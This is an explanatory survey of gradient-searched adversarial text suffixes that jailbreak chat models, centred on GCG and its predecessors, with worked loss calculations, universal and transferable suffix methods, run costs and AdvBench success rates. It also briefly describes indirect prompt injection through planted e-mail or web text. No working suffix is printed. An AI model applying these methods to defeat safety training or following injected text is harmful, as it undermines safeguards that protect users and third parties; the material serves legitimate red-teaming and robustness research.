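# Text jailbreaks made of appended tokens, and how they compare with adversarial images

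## What is an adversarial string, and what must a reader know first?

An adversarial string is a short run of text that an attacker adds to a request to get a chat model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. A computer search picks the string piece by piece, and the result rarely makes sense to people. Researchers have studied these strings intensively since 2023, partly because they can get around chatbots' safeguards and partly because researchers can use them to measure how well those safeguards hold.

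A harmless example is a chat model that a publisher has trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is, and the model declines. The user then sends the identical question followed by about twenty odd-looking tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), and the reply opens with "Sure, here is the name of the murderer".

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran the same kind of experiment with harmful requests. They optimised twenty tokens per request using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that improves the string by swapping one token at a time. With these tokens appended, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model of that year, complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, complied with 56. Both models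 are now old and small, so these figures are historical, but nearly all later work builds on the set-up.

### Where the string goes

Before a chat model receives the user's message, the application wraps it in a chat template, a fixed layout that turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens. A sequence containing an adversarial string runs as follows.

| Part of the input, in order | Who supplies it |
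|---|---|
| System text: standing instructions, such as "be helpful and do no harm" | Developer |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Application |
| Adversarial prefix, if the attacker uses one | User |
| The request | User |
| Adversarial suffix, if the attacker uses one | User |
| Marker that opens the model's reply | Application |

The user controls only the middle of the text the model reads. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made this restriction explicit. An attacker may put anything inside their own message but can't change the markers or the earlier turns. If X is the attacker's text, the model generates its reply from P_pre‖X‖P_post, where ‖ means joining end to end and the attacker can't change either P. P_post is only a few tokens long, but it makes the attack much harder. Some earlier work had let the attacker choose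 the last tokens before the model's output, which doesn't match how chatbots work.

"Prefix" and "suffix" describe the string's place relative to the request and nothing more. In both cases the model processes the string before it produces the first token of its reply. (Some papers also use "prefix" for the first words of the reply. Those words are called the affirmative opening here.)

Most work uses suffixes, apparently more from habit than because the end works best. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with prefixes and with suffixes on 100 harmful requests against five open models of about seven billion parameters. Qwen2.5 answered more requests with prefixes (60%) than with suffixes (45%). Suffixes did better on the other four models, by 94% to 71% on Mistral and by one to eight points on the rest. A string can also sit inside the request. *SlotGCG* (2026)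 reports a pilot on 50 prompts that tried every possible slot, and the end of the prompt was never the best. The pilot compared the search's progress after 100 steps, not how many requests the model answered, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### The terms

A model's *vocabulary* is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, usually tens of thousands. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from this list. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, the vector of numbers that represents it, and everything it computes after that is arithmetic on vectors.

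Given the n tokens so far, written x₁:ₙ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This *next-token probability* is written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ). To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

An attacker can therefore put a number on how close the model is to complying. Choose an *affirmative opening*, such as "Sure, here is", call it x*, and define the *loss* as

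$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where H is the number of tokens in the opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 after the bare question about the murderer. The product is 0.0045 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 5.4. If a string lifts the three to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the product is 0.513 and the loss falls to about 0.67. The search never looks at the rest of the answer. It doesn't usually need to, since models that begin by complying tend to carry on, as both Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues observed.

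The *gradient* gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient to adjust the input.

*Alignment training* teaches a model to refuse. A newly trained language model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and train it towards the replies that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The resulting model helps with most requests and declines some, but it generally keeps the ability to produce the unwanted text. Zou and colleagues compare this approach to repairing a model that can already generate harmful content.

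A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only send text and read the output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box more strictly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but the term seldom implies that much in papers on language models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who sees token probabilities but not the weights or gradients.

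A string is *universal* if it works for many different requests, and it *transfers* if it works on a model that the search never used. The search runs on the source model, and the attacker then tries the string on the target model. A string can have either property without the other. For example, it could work for nearly every request on one model and fail on another. Universality is also a matter of degree. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on the small open model Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best on somewhere between 20% and 60%.

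The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests that the model answers harmfully. Many of these requests come from the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built. Papers differ a good deal in how they decide whether an answer is harmful. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the task, using human judgement where needed. Eddoubi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that grades each answer from 0 to 1, and required at least 0.65. Other papers count every reply that doesn't open with a stock refusal, so gibberish counts as a success. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

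The number of tries also affects the attack success rate (ASR). On Vicuna, the prefixes of Eddoubi and colleagues succeeded on 83% of requests when tried only in their original position, and on 99% when a success in either position counted. Some of that gain surely comes from the second try. ASRs from different papers therefore can't be ranked directly against each other.

### How these strings differ from hand-written jailbreaks

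A jailbreak is any prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions, and the first ones were ordinary prose. Carlini and colleagues recall users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say. Other users ask the model to play a character who has no rules. NIST sorts such manual methods into two families. The first, which includes role play, exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The second disguises the request, for instance in an uncommon language or an encoding that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover.

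A person can see the purpose of a role-play prompt by reading it, but an adversarial string has no readable meaning because the search keeps whatever tokens lower the loss. Carlini and colleagues say they made no effort to keep their attacks meaningful. Programs now write readable jailbreaks too, so automation alone doesn't distinguish adversarial strings from other jailbreaks. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes one such program, PAIR, in which a second language model drafts a prompt, sees how the target responds and revises. PAIR works with sentences and needs only black-box access, whereas GCG works with tokens and needs gradients.

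### How an image enters a language model

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In the common design, a vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A projection, usually a small network trained for the purpose, converts each of these into a vector of the same length as a token embedding. The resulting vectors are called image tokens, although they correspond to no entry in the vocabulary. The language model processes them and the text embeddings together, in the same layers. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the combined input as [p₁, …, p_Tv, e₁, …, e_Tt], with T_v projected image vectors followed by the embeddings of T_t text tokens. The image usually comes first, according to *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes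 the overall design as typical of current models. To make an *adversarial image*, an attacker optimises pixels instead of a string of tokens, until the model gives a reply it would otherwise refuse to give.

### Who would attack, and why researchers do

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attackers. A malicious user types the string into the chat to get a forbidden answer and has no need to hide it. A malicious third party never talks to the model but plants text in an e-mail or web page that an honest user's assistant reads. The planted text then takes over the assistant's behaviour, for example by making it forward the user's private mail. NIST calls this second route indirect prompt injection and notes that the victim is often the user. The third party may have to keep the string inconspicuous. Most experiments on adversarial strings assume a malicious user.

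Researchers have two reasons for building these attacks, and the same result can matter a lot for one and very little for the other. The first is real misuse. A white-box attack on an open model is not much of a threat by itself, because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) adds that white-box methods are often infeasible against proprietary models, and that the jailbreaks people share online tend to be readable templates such as role play. Strings matter for misuse mainly if they transfer, since an attacker could then find a string on an open model and use it on a closed one.

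The second reason is to measure worst-case behaviour. Engineers may want to know what a self-driving car does in the worst possible situation even if they expect nobody to cause it deliberately, and Carlini and colleagues describe most of their own work this way. A successful attack shows that a failure exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the search may have been too weak. The text attacks available in 2023 turned out to have this problem.

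### The puzzle

Text ought to be harder to attack with than images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient in small steps, but can only replace a token with another token. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that existing text searches mostly failed against an aligned model, while adversarial images worked easily. A month later Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open models also worked, at very uneven rates, on commercial chatbots including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same with images on more than 40 vision-language models, the images broke every model they had been optimised on and almost no others. Adversarial images were therefore easier to make than adversarial strings but transferred less well. The contrast may be less sharp than it first looked, since *VRSA* (2025) describes GCG and similar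 white-box attacks as transferring only to a limited extent to closed models.

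## How did earlier automatic text attacks work, and where did they fall short?

An attacker filling twenty positions from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible strings, which is too many to try, so the attacker needs the gradient to narrow the search. But token embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a small gradient step from one of them almost always ends at a vector that matches no token. A user can't enter such a vector as text, even though the model can process it.

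One fix is to move to the nearest real token after every step, but the search can then get stuck. Suppose two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line, the search starts at 0, and each step moves it 0.1 to the right. Rounding returns it to 0 every time. Bigger steps would escape, but the gradient is a poor guide to what lies far from the current point. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tried a version of this method and found that it converged more slowly than swapping whole tokens. Rounding only once, at the end, doesn't work well either. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, point to earlier work in which a well-optimised set of vectors lost much of its effect when the researchers replaced each vector with the nearest token.

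By early 2023 researchers had two better approaches. One swapped whole tokens and used the gradient only to guess which swaps were worth trying. The other replaced the tokens with continuous variables, optimised those, and converted the result back into tokens. Both are still used as baselines. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, includes them in its comparison of 14 methods.

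### Guessing which swap will help

Testing every single-token swap in a twenty-token string would take a million runs of the model (20 positions times 50,000 tokens). Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced all those runs with one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient. If the current token a has embedding e_a, the estimated change in the loss from replacing it with token b is

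$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}$$

Wallace and colleagues use this form. They compute the estimate by subtracting the old embedding from the new one, multiplying each component of the difference by the matching component of the gradient, and adding up the results. The original HotFlip formula takes the gradient with respect to the choice of character instead of its embedding, but the idea is the same.

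Suppose embeddings have only two components, the current token is at (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1). The estimated change in loss is (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3 for a token at (0, 2), and −0.3 for a token at (0.9, 1.1). The first token looks ten times better, but it is also ten times further away, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over that distance. If the current loss is 2, the formula predicts a loss of −1 for the first token, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. The estimate is useful for ranking candidates, but it isn't a reliable measure of how good a swap is. The methods differ largely in how they deal with this.

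HotFlip itself relied fairly heavily on the estimate. It attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them by topic, and it tried to raise the loss on the correct topic. It ranked character changes by the estimate and used a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts (here, ten) and extends the most promising ones. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with 90% confidence. The altered text also had to keep its meaning, which is easy with typos but hard with whole words. A word-level version found suitable one- or two-word changes for only 2% of the film reviews in its test.

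Wallace and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adding text without changing the original input. They looked for universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever the input. To find one, they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to pick perhaps 20 candidate tokens for each position, and then measured the loss for each candidate. Checking many candidates instead of only the top-ranked one greatly improved the results.

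Wallace and colleagues tested three models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word cut the models' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less, even though the search had used only two of the three models. They also found six tokens that made the smallest GPT-2 write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and a version three times its size did so 58% of the time. However, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, and the search aimed at a general kind of content, which is easier to produce than one exact phrase.

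*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search to find out what language models had learned. For one position at a time, it takes the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once for each, and keeps the one that performs best. It picks the candidates on one batch of examples and tests them on another, to avoid tokens that suit only the first batch. With the resulting prompt, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91% of the time, against 85% with a hand-written prompt. The purpose was harmless, but the same search works for any loss, and GCG later built on it.

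Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to improve the gradient-based estimate. Their method, ARCA, places several random tokens in the position it is updating, computes a gradient at each, and averages the gradients. They conjecture that this average approximates the loss better across the whole vocabulary than a single gradient at the current token. ARCA then computes the exact objective for the best candidates, as AutoPrompt does.

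ARCA can also search for the output and the prompt together. In this search, the usual gradient reflects how an output token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the earlier text makes that token. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly from the model's next-token probabilities. This matters a great deal if the attacker doesn't know in advance which output to aim for. With a fixed target, such as an affirmative opening, the added part doesn't affect the ranking, and all of ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt comes from the averaging.

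That advantage was real but limited. Jones and colleagues looked for short prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a given toxic comment. When the comment was three tokens long, every method failed more than half the time. Because some comments may have had no working prompt, they also computed the success rate over only the comments that at least one run had solved. On those, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%.

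### Replacing tokens with continuous variables

GBDA, the method of Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position. The scores at a position determine a probability π_j for each token j, and the model receives a blend of embeddings weighted by those probabilities:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j} \pi_j\, e(j)$$

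The scores can change by any amount, however small, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The risk is that the search settles on a blend, say 60% of one token and 40% of another, that behaves unlike either. GBDA therefore adds random noise to the scores g and sharpens the result with a temperature T (the Gumbel-softmax method):

$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\Theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

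Here Θ_j is the score of token j and g_j is its noise. As the temperature T approaches zero, each draw approaches a single token, so at a low temperature the search works with inputs close to real text.

Once the search ends, GBDA draws tokens from the final probabilities and tries them. Some draws fail even if the loss on the blends was low, so Guo and colleagues allowed up to 100 draws. The attack cut a news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. They also noticed that any attack that picks tokens directly can produce text that the tokenizer splits differently. For example, a search may choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". About 2% of their tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the attack.

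GBDA did much worse when the target was an exact piece of generated text. In the test with three-token comments, it scored 4%, while ARCA scored 58%. This may slightly understate GBDA's performance, because Jones and colleagues took the most probable token at each position instead of drawing many samples.

PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, fixes the step-and-round approach by slightly changing it. It keeps a continuous vector for each position. At each step, it finds the real token nearest each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the vectors without rounding them. In the example with tokens at 0 and 1, the continuous value moves to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and the nearest token changes from 0 to 1 on the sixth step, when the value passes the midpoint. Small steps can now add up, and every gradient comes from a real token sequence.

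Wen and colleagues built PEZ to write prompts for image generators and text classifiers. On film reviews, its prompts brought GPT-2 Large to about 88% accuracy, roughly level with competing methods. Vectors that didn't have to match real tokens reached 93%, so restricting prompts to tokens lowered accuracy by about five points. But the token prompts also improved larger models from other developers, while the vectors couldn't transfer at all.

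### What happened on chat models

Most of these successes were against classifiers, or against models that only continue text. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA in the chat setting. This is harder than the setting Jones and colleagues used, because the reply marker separates the attacker's tokens from the output. Carlini and colleagues left out HotFlip and the universal triggers because ARCA already generalised and outperformed them.

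They took harmless conversations, cut each one off after a random number of rounds, and searched for up to 30 tokens that would make the next reply contain a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They placed the tokens before or after the user's question. GPT-2 had no chat or safety training, LLaMA was trained for chat but with no explicit attempt to align it, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned against toxic output.

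| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Token distance mattered a lot on LLaMA, where moving the attack tokens to the other side of the question raised ARCA's success rate from 2% to 61%. On Vicuna, almost nothing worked in either position. The 8% success rate there may be slightly too high, because any reply containing the phrase counted as a success. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

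The bottom row could mean that Vicuna's fine-tuning was a good defence, or only that the searches were too weak. (The search method did turn out to matter: Zou and colleagues later compared AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ with GCG, and GCG beat all three.)

### Testing the attacks on problems with known answers

To tell the two explanations apart, Carlini and colleagues needed cases in which they knew that a working input existed. They made them by brute force on GPT-2, with harmless targets:

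1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia that nearly always leads to the same next token. One example is "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always follows with "Obama".
2. Put every possible string of a given length in front of that text, or a million random strings if there are too many, and record what the model produces.
3. Choose the rarest output as the target. If the text in front is "The first name [", for instance, the model will probably close the bracket after "Barack" instead of writing "Obama".
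4. Give the attack the same text and the same number of free tokens, and ask it to produce that target. Any string that works counts, whether or not it is the one that brute force found.

The attacks could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. Brute force solves every case by construction, but ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues allowed ten times as many tokens as a solution required, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

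Given these numbers, a failed attack is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a working string or not, and a search finds existing strings 11% of the time. If the search fails, the probability that no string exists rises from 50% to only about 53%. The figure for Vicuna could differ. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 because brute force on larger models took too much computation, and they deliberately chose outputs with a probability of about one in a million. They argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so searches that fail there are unlikely to do better on aligned models.

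The check can't show that Vicuna had a working string. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better text search may be able to make an otherwise aligned model produce harmful output. They based this partly on the fact that existing searches missed answers known to exist, and partly on their image experiments, in which optimised pixels already made models built on similar language models produce harmful output. Those experiments show that some input vectors do lead to harmful output. But an image can supply vectors that match no token, so it was possible that no typed string would have the same effect.

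## How does greedy coordinate gradient search find a suffix?

Carlini and colleagues had thought a stronger text search was possible, and a month later Zou and colleagues published one, called GCG. Most of its parts already existed. The affirmative opening came from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, and the search is AutoPrompt's with one change. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and credit their results to how they combined the parts.

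### What the search aims for

GCG targets only the first words of the reply, an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For the question about the detective novel, the target would be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer", and the rest of the reply can be anything. Zou and colleagues see two problems with targeting a complete harmful answer instead. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and the model may be far more likely to write an answer other than the target. A target that answers one request also doesn't help find a string that works for many.

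The search problem is then

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \; \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where 𝓛 is the negative log-probability of the opening, V is the size of the vocabulary, and 𝓘 is the set of positions that the suffix occupies among the n input tokens. The search may put any token at those positions and leaves the rest of the input alone.

Manual jailbreaks already relied on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started, by telling it to begin its reply with "Sure". Zou and colleagues describe that approach as only marginally successful, since the model can ignore the instruction. GCG instead searches for any tokens that make that opening likely, whether or not they read as an instruction. The resulting suffixes also seem to do more than make the opening likely, which is all the loss measures. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the opening into the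 model's reply themselves, GCG suffixes still increased compliance more than random suffixes did.

The target opening has to repeat the request because a suffix can make "Sure" likely without making the model comply. For example, a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" would give a low loss on "Sure", but the model would then tell a joke. If the target continues with "here is the name of the murderer", the same suffix gives a high loss, because a model about to tell a joke is unlikely to write those words. Carlini and colleagues had often succeeded with a single target token when they attacked through images, but an image gives the attacker more to adjust.

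Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on each token of the opening during GCG runs and concluded that most of the difficulty lies in the first one. In the three-token example from the first section, the tokens contribute 4.6, 0.7 and 0.1 to the loss before the attack, so the first token accounts for about 85% of the total. But suffixes optimised for the first token alone fell short on the content of the request, and Liu and colleagues had to continue the search with the full opening.

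### One step of the search

The suffix starts as twenty arbitrary tokens, for instance a row of exclamation marks. Each step then changes one of them:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current input. For each of the 20 positions, this gives an estimate of how every token in the vocabulary would affect the loss if it stood there.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidate swaps.
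3. Pick a position at random, then a token at random from that position's list, and make a copy of the suffix with that one token changed. Do this 512 times.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and discard the rest.

The estimates in the first step are HotFlip's in slightly different notation. GCG represents the token at a position as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The model turns this list into an embedding by multiplying it by the table of all embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for token b at a position that now holds token a is therefore

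$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (\text{one-hot})_b} = e_b^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}$$

HotFlip also subtracts the same product for the current token. GCG can leave this out because the amount is identical for every possible replacement at a position, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The omission would affect comparisons between positions, but GCG never makes them. It keeps 256 candidates for every position, even one where no swap looks promising.

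GCG uses the estimates only to choose which tokens make the shortlist. The 256th token is then as likely to be tested as the first, and GCG keeps the tested swap with the lowest exact loss. Zou and colleagues report that testing every possible swap typically performs well but takes too much computation in most settings. GCG tests about a tenth of its shortlist at each step, and the shortlist is a small part of all possible swaps.

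The loss can also rise from one step to the next, because in Zou and colleagues' algorithm the best of the 512 copies replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher. When they made suffixes to try on other models, they used the one with the lowest loss from the run.

### A worked example

As an example, we can use the model that won't reveal the murderer, with a suffix of two positions and a vocabulary of five tokens. We treat each embedding as a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

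| Token | lamp | tea | river | seven | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Let u be the embedding in the first position and v the embedding in the second, and suppose that the loss on "Sure, here is the name of the murderer" happens to be

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = 1 + (u-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v+1)^2$$

A real model's loss has no such formula, and an attacker can only find its value by running the model.

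The suffix starts as "river river", so u and v are both 0. The loss is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the model gives the opening a probability of e⁻²·⁵, or about 8%. The gradient is 2(u − 1) = −2 in the first position and v + 1 = 1 in the second. Since the current embeddings are 0, the estimated change for any swap is the gradient times the new token's embedding. Keeping the best two tokens for each position leaves four candidates, and we'll assume the batch is large enough to test them all.

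| Swap | Estimated change | Loss predicted from the estimate | Exact loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" in first position | −6 | −3.5 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| "seven" in first position | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| "lamp" in second position | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| "tea" in second position | −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 14% |

"Blue" has by far the best estimate but is the worst of the four swaps. It lies in the right direction but goes too far past the low point at 1, so the loss rises again. A search that took the best estimate would cut the probability of the opening from 8% to 0.4%. GCG tests the swaps and keeps "seven", which gives the lowest loss. "Seven" nearly triples the probability, while "lamp", which has the same estimate, leaves it unchanged.

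The next step starts from "seven river" and computes new gradients. Swapping "tea" into the second position lowers the loss to 1 and raises the probability to 37%, the best result possible with this vocabulary.

### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt, as Shin and colleagues describe it, shortlists and tests tokens in the same way, but only at one position, picked in advance, while GCG considers swaps at all positions at every step. If AutoPrompt had picked the second position in the worked example, its best swap would have been "tea", with a loss of 2.0, even though a swap in the first position could have reached 1.5.

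Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect. They gave both methods 512 tests per step, so GCG's advantage did not come from running the model more often. They also gave both methods a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. If they ran AutoPrompt exactly as they describe it, it had only 256 different swaps to test at its one position in each step, so at least half of its 512 tests were repeats. This may explain some of GCG's advantage. They expected that GCG could be improved further, for example by combining its all-positions search with ARCA.

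Each step takes one gradient computation and 512 exact tests, so a full run of 500 steps makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact tests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching figure of 513,000 model evaluations for an attack on two models, or 513 per model per step.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimised for one request may work on a few others by accident. To get one that works on most of them, Zou and colleagues changed the search so that it optimises a single suffix against 25 requests. Each request has its own target opening, such as "Sure, here is the name of the murderer" for one and "Sure, here is the plot of the final chapter" for another. At each position, the shortlist now comes from the sum of the gradients:

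$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}256\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \nabla_{e_{p_i}} \mathcal{L}_j\Big)$$

Here p_i is the suffix token at position i, 𝓛_j is the loss on request j, and m_c is the number of requests in use so far. Zou and colleagues first scale each gradient to length one so that a request with a very steep loss doesn't dominate the sum. The search then tests each of the 512 copies on all the requests in use and keeps the copy with the lowest total loss.

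The search begins with one request and adds another only once the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all 25 from the start. It also saves computation in the early steps, because each step takes 512 tests per request, or 12,800 with all 25.

Suffixes made this way sometimes contain readable phrases. One included an instruction to restate the first sentence and put "Sure" in front, which nearly describes the target opening. Nothing in the search favored readable text, and it had started from an arbitrary string. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such phrases appear more often when the search uses several requests and models, but they didn't measure this, and they say other suffixes show much less structure.

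### Several models at once

The search can also add up the losses and gradients from several models, so that a suffix has to work on all of them to score well. Zou and colleagues did this to find suffixes that would transfer to models they had no access to, including commercial chatbots. They ran the search twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and once on those two plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B.

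Adding the gradients only makes sense if the models share a tokenizer. At each position, a model's gradient is a list with one number per vocabulary entry. If two models have the same vocabulary, the 700th numbers in both lists refer to the same token, and their sum estimates how well that token would work on the two models together. Otherwise, the 700th numbers refer to unrelated tokens, and the lists may differ in length. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, so they share a tokenizer.

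An attacker can add the one-hot gradients from Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B because the two models read the same tokens. Their embeddings have different lengths, so an attacker who optimised embeddings directly couldn't add the gradients. The models need to share a tokenizer only during the search, since the finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a model with any tokenizer.

### What a run costs

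Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, ran the version with four models and 25 requests on two A100s, Nvidia data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A step took more than 80 seconds, so they estimated that the full 500 steps would take about 12 hours. For the basic version, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives roughly two hours per request. At that rate, separate suffixes for 100 requests would take about 200 hours, so the 12-hour universal run would save much of that time if its one suffix worked on most of them. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

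Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, which can succeed with one to five gradient computations. Half a day on two rented processors is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one suffix. The running time is more of a problem for researchers, who want thousands of suffixes for many models and often shorten the search to get them.

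### The AdvBench benchmark

Existing benchmarks for attacks on language models tested narrow tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Zou and colleagues therefore built AdvBench, which has two parts with 500 items each:

- **Harmful strings** are pieces of text such as threats, abuse, misinformation and dangerous advice. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The strings are 3 to 44 LLaMA tokens long, with an average of 16. There is no request in this test, and the adversarial tokens make up the whole of the user's message.
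- **Harmful behaviours** are instructions on the same themes. The attacker appends a suffix to the instruction, and a reasonable attempt is enough.

A language model wrote most of the strings and behaviours in AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored version of Vicuna and asked for ten more of the same kind. This produced a large benchmark with little manual work, but the items overlap. For example, two of the 15 behaviours printed in the paper are requests for how to steal an identity, worded slightly differently. So when a suffix works on new AdvBench behaviours, they may closely resemble the ones used to make it.

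### Results on the attacked models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same targets, 20 tokens and 500 steps for all four methods.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per behaviour | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
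| One suffix for 25 behaviours | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix on 100 new behaviours | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

PEZ and GBDA produced none of the exact strings on either model. On behaviours, their success rates were at most 11% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama-2. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them because they optimised 16 suffixes in parallel for 500 steps, a total of 8,000 gradient computations. Even if each gradient computation takes as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model, they had about a tenth of GCG's computation. AutoPrompt is the better comparison because it had the same number of tests as GCG.

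Making a model output an exact string is the hardest test of the search, because nearly correct output counts as a failure. GCG clearly did best on Vicuna, where its average final loss was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for AutoPrompt, 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA. This suggests that GCG misses far fewer of the existing solutions than earlier searches did.

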